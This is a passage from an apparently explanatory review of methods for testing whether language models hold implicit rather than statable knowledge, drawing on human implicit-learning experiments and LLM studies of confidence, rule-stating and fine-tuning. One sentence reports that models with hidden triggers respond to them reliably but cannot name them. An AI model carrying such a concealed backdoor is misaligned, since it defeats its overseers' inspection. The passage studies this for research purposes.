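To check whether one test is less sensitive than the other, the experimenter should give both to a model that certainly knows the rule, then weaken that knowledge until each test stops detecting it. If the test of the stated rule stops detecting it much earlier than the sorting test, a failure to state a rule is weak evidence of implicit knowledge. Matching the two tests, as Shanks and St. John recommend, reduces the difference in sensitivity. The response scale can also make a test less sensitive. *Do LLMs Know What They Know?* (2026) cites a study in which more than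 78% of models' confidence ratings fell on three round numbers. A model that rates nearly everything 90 can't express a small difference in confidence, so the experimenter could instead ask it which of two answers is more likely to be right.

The answer key can cause the same mistake. When Ma and Xu asked o3-mini for the rule behind the paired words, it often said that it rejected any sentence that differed from those it had seen. It missed the rule they wanted but described its own answers well. Scoring its stated rule against those answers would show this.

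The experimenter can allow for loss aversion in betting by varying the stakes or removing the possibility of loss, and should check which answers the model declines to bet on. In Kumaran's tests, models without written reasoning declined more often after wrong answers than after right ones, for every combination of model and question set. Their decisions therefore gave some information about accuracy, even though their stated confidence partly depended on something else.

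If training may have suppressed a report, the experimenter can ask for the same information without requiring the suppressed words. For the recipe model, the prompt could assign a letter to each of ten common ingredients and ask which five letters stand for ingredients the model never uses. A copy trained on a different list would provide the baseline. If the recipe model chose the right letters but could not write the names, it would know the list and only have trouble producing the words.

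An invented explanation may be correct by luck or because it would fit any model. Blandfort and Pawar test for the second case by asking about AI agents in general. Their fine-tuning experiments suggest a stricter measure, which is whether a model can predict how it departs from the average model. They found that models agree with a given statement at similar rates but differ in how far they depart from the average, so a model can't use a general picture of AI systems to predict its own departures. For a rule learned from examples, the equivalent is to check whether the stated rule predicts the model's own mistakes.

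If a model may know a rule but not follow it, the researcher should state the rule for the model and then make it easier to carry out, for example by asking for a single action. If only the second change improves performance, the main problem was not that the model lacked the rule.

Implicit knowledge is harder to establish than explicit knowledge because it is defined partly by the absence of awareness. The memory researcher Paul Reber (2013), not to be confused with Arthur Reber of the grammar experiments, describes this as the problem of proving a negative. Ruling out a weak or biased test makes implicit knowledge more likely, but a better test might still find that the learner was aware. Researchers can get stronger evidence by predicting how implicit and explicit knowledge should behave differently and testing those predictions.

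### One kind of knowledge or several abilities

Shanks and St. John start from the hypothesis that learners have one store of conscious knowledge, and that the tests differ in how sensitively they measure it. If a learner needs 2 units of knowledge to sort strings above chance and 6 units to state a rule, someone with 4 units will sort above chance but be unable to state the rule, although only one kind of knowledge is involved. On the alternative view, performing the task, judging an answer, stating a rule and using it flexibly are partly separate abilities, and a learner can acquire one without the others.

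Several findings fit the first view. People who couldn't state a grammar could often recognise its letter pairs, and Alamia's multiple-choice questions detected knowledge that an open question had missed. Zheng and colleagues found that models that stated rules better also tended to perform better, especially on tasks that involved choosing items, where the correlation was 0.72. The inarticulate gap generally shrinks as models get larger, and Sherburn and colleagues saw a similar improvement from GPT-3 to GPT-4.

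If the thresholds never changed, nobody could state a rule and then fail to sort by it, so GPT-6 Astra's failures are a problem for the simplest form of this view. Its defenders can reply that the threshold depends on the test, and that the same amount of knowledge is enough to choose a rule from a list but not to control a robot, which is harder. A change that improved one ability and harmed the other would be stronger evidence that they are separate, because a change in a single store of knowledge could not easily have both effects.

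Hayes and Broadbent seemed to have found such evidence in 1988. Participants tried to make a simulated person friendly by choosing attitudes, which the experimenters numbered from 1 (very unfriendly) to 12 (loving). In one version, the simulated person replied according to this rule:

reply = participant's attitude − 2 + r

Here r was −1, 0 or 1 at random. In the delayed version, the reply depended on the participant's previous attitude instead of the current one. People could accurately describe the rule in the immediate version but not in the delayed one. The experimenters then changed −2 to +2. Without an extra task, this disrupted people more in the delayed version. When they also had to produce random letters or digits, it disrupted them more in the immediate version. Hayes and Broadbent argued that the extra task occupied the working memory that explicit learning needs but did not interfere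 with a separate implicit system.

Green and Shanks repeated the experiments in 1993 and found that the rule change affected both versions about equally, with or without the extra task. They suggested that the original result came from including people who had learned very little before the rule changed. Dienes and Scott later found that generating random numbers interfered only with answers that people credited to rules or memories. This is better evidence for separate kinds of knowledge, although it does not show an effect in opposite directions.

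In the recipe experiment, training raised compliance and lowered naming scores. But the naming scores rose and fell with how readily the model wrote the five words, so they can't show that one kind of knowledge increased while another decreased.

Evidence from inside language models gives more support to the view that these abilities are separate. Kumaran and colleagues found that token probabilities and stated confidence each predicted when models would decline a question, even after the researchers adjusted the stated ratings to match accuracy. In Gemma 3, noticing an injected concept and naming it relied on largely separate parts of the model. Models with hidden triggers responded reliably to the trigger but could not name it. The usual explanation, the reversal curse, concerns the direction in which they had learned the connection, not how well they had learned it. *Comprehension Without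 Competence* (2025) makes the stronger claim that models explain procedures and carry them out through separate, uncoordinated pathways. Its main evidence is that models can explain a procedure, such as comparing decimals, that they can't reliably carry out. But a single store of knowledge could produce the same failure if carrying out the procedure is harder than explaining it.

Fine-tuning would allow a more direct comparison. An experimenter could teach one model a pattern by imitation and another the same pattern by reward, then test both at many points during training. If the same knowledge determines both scores, models that follow the pattern equally well should also state it equally well, however they learned it. Agarwal's two trained models come close to this comparison. They followed the ban about equally often, but the one trained by imitation named more than twice as many of the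 ingredients. However, both models almost always complied, and equal scores near the maximum can hide a difference in how firmly each learned the pattern. A useful comparison would need models that still make plenty of mistakes, and a naming score that an untrained model cannot earn by guessing.
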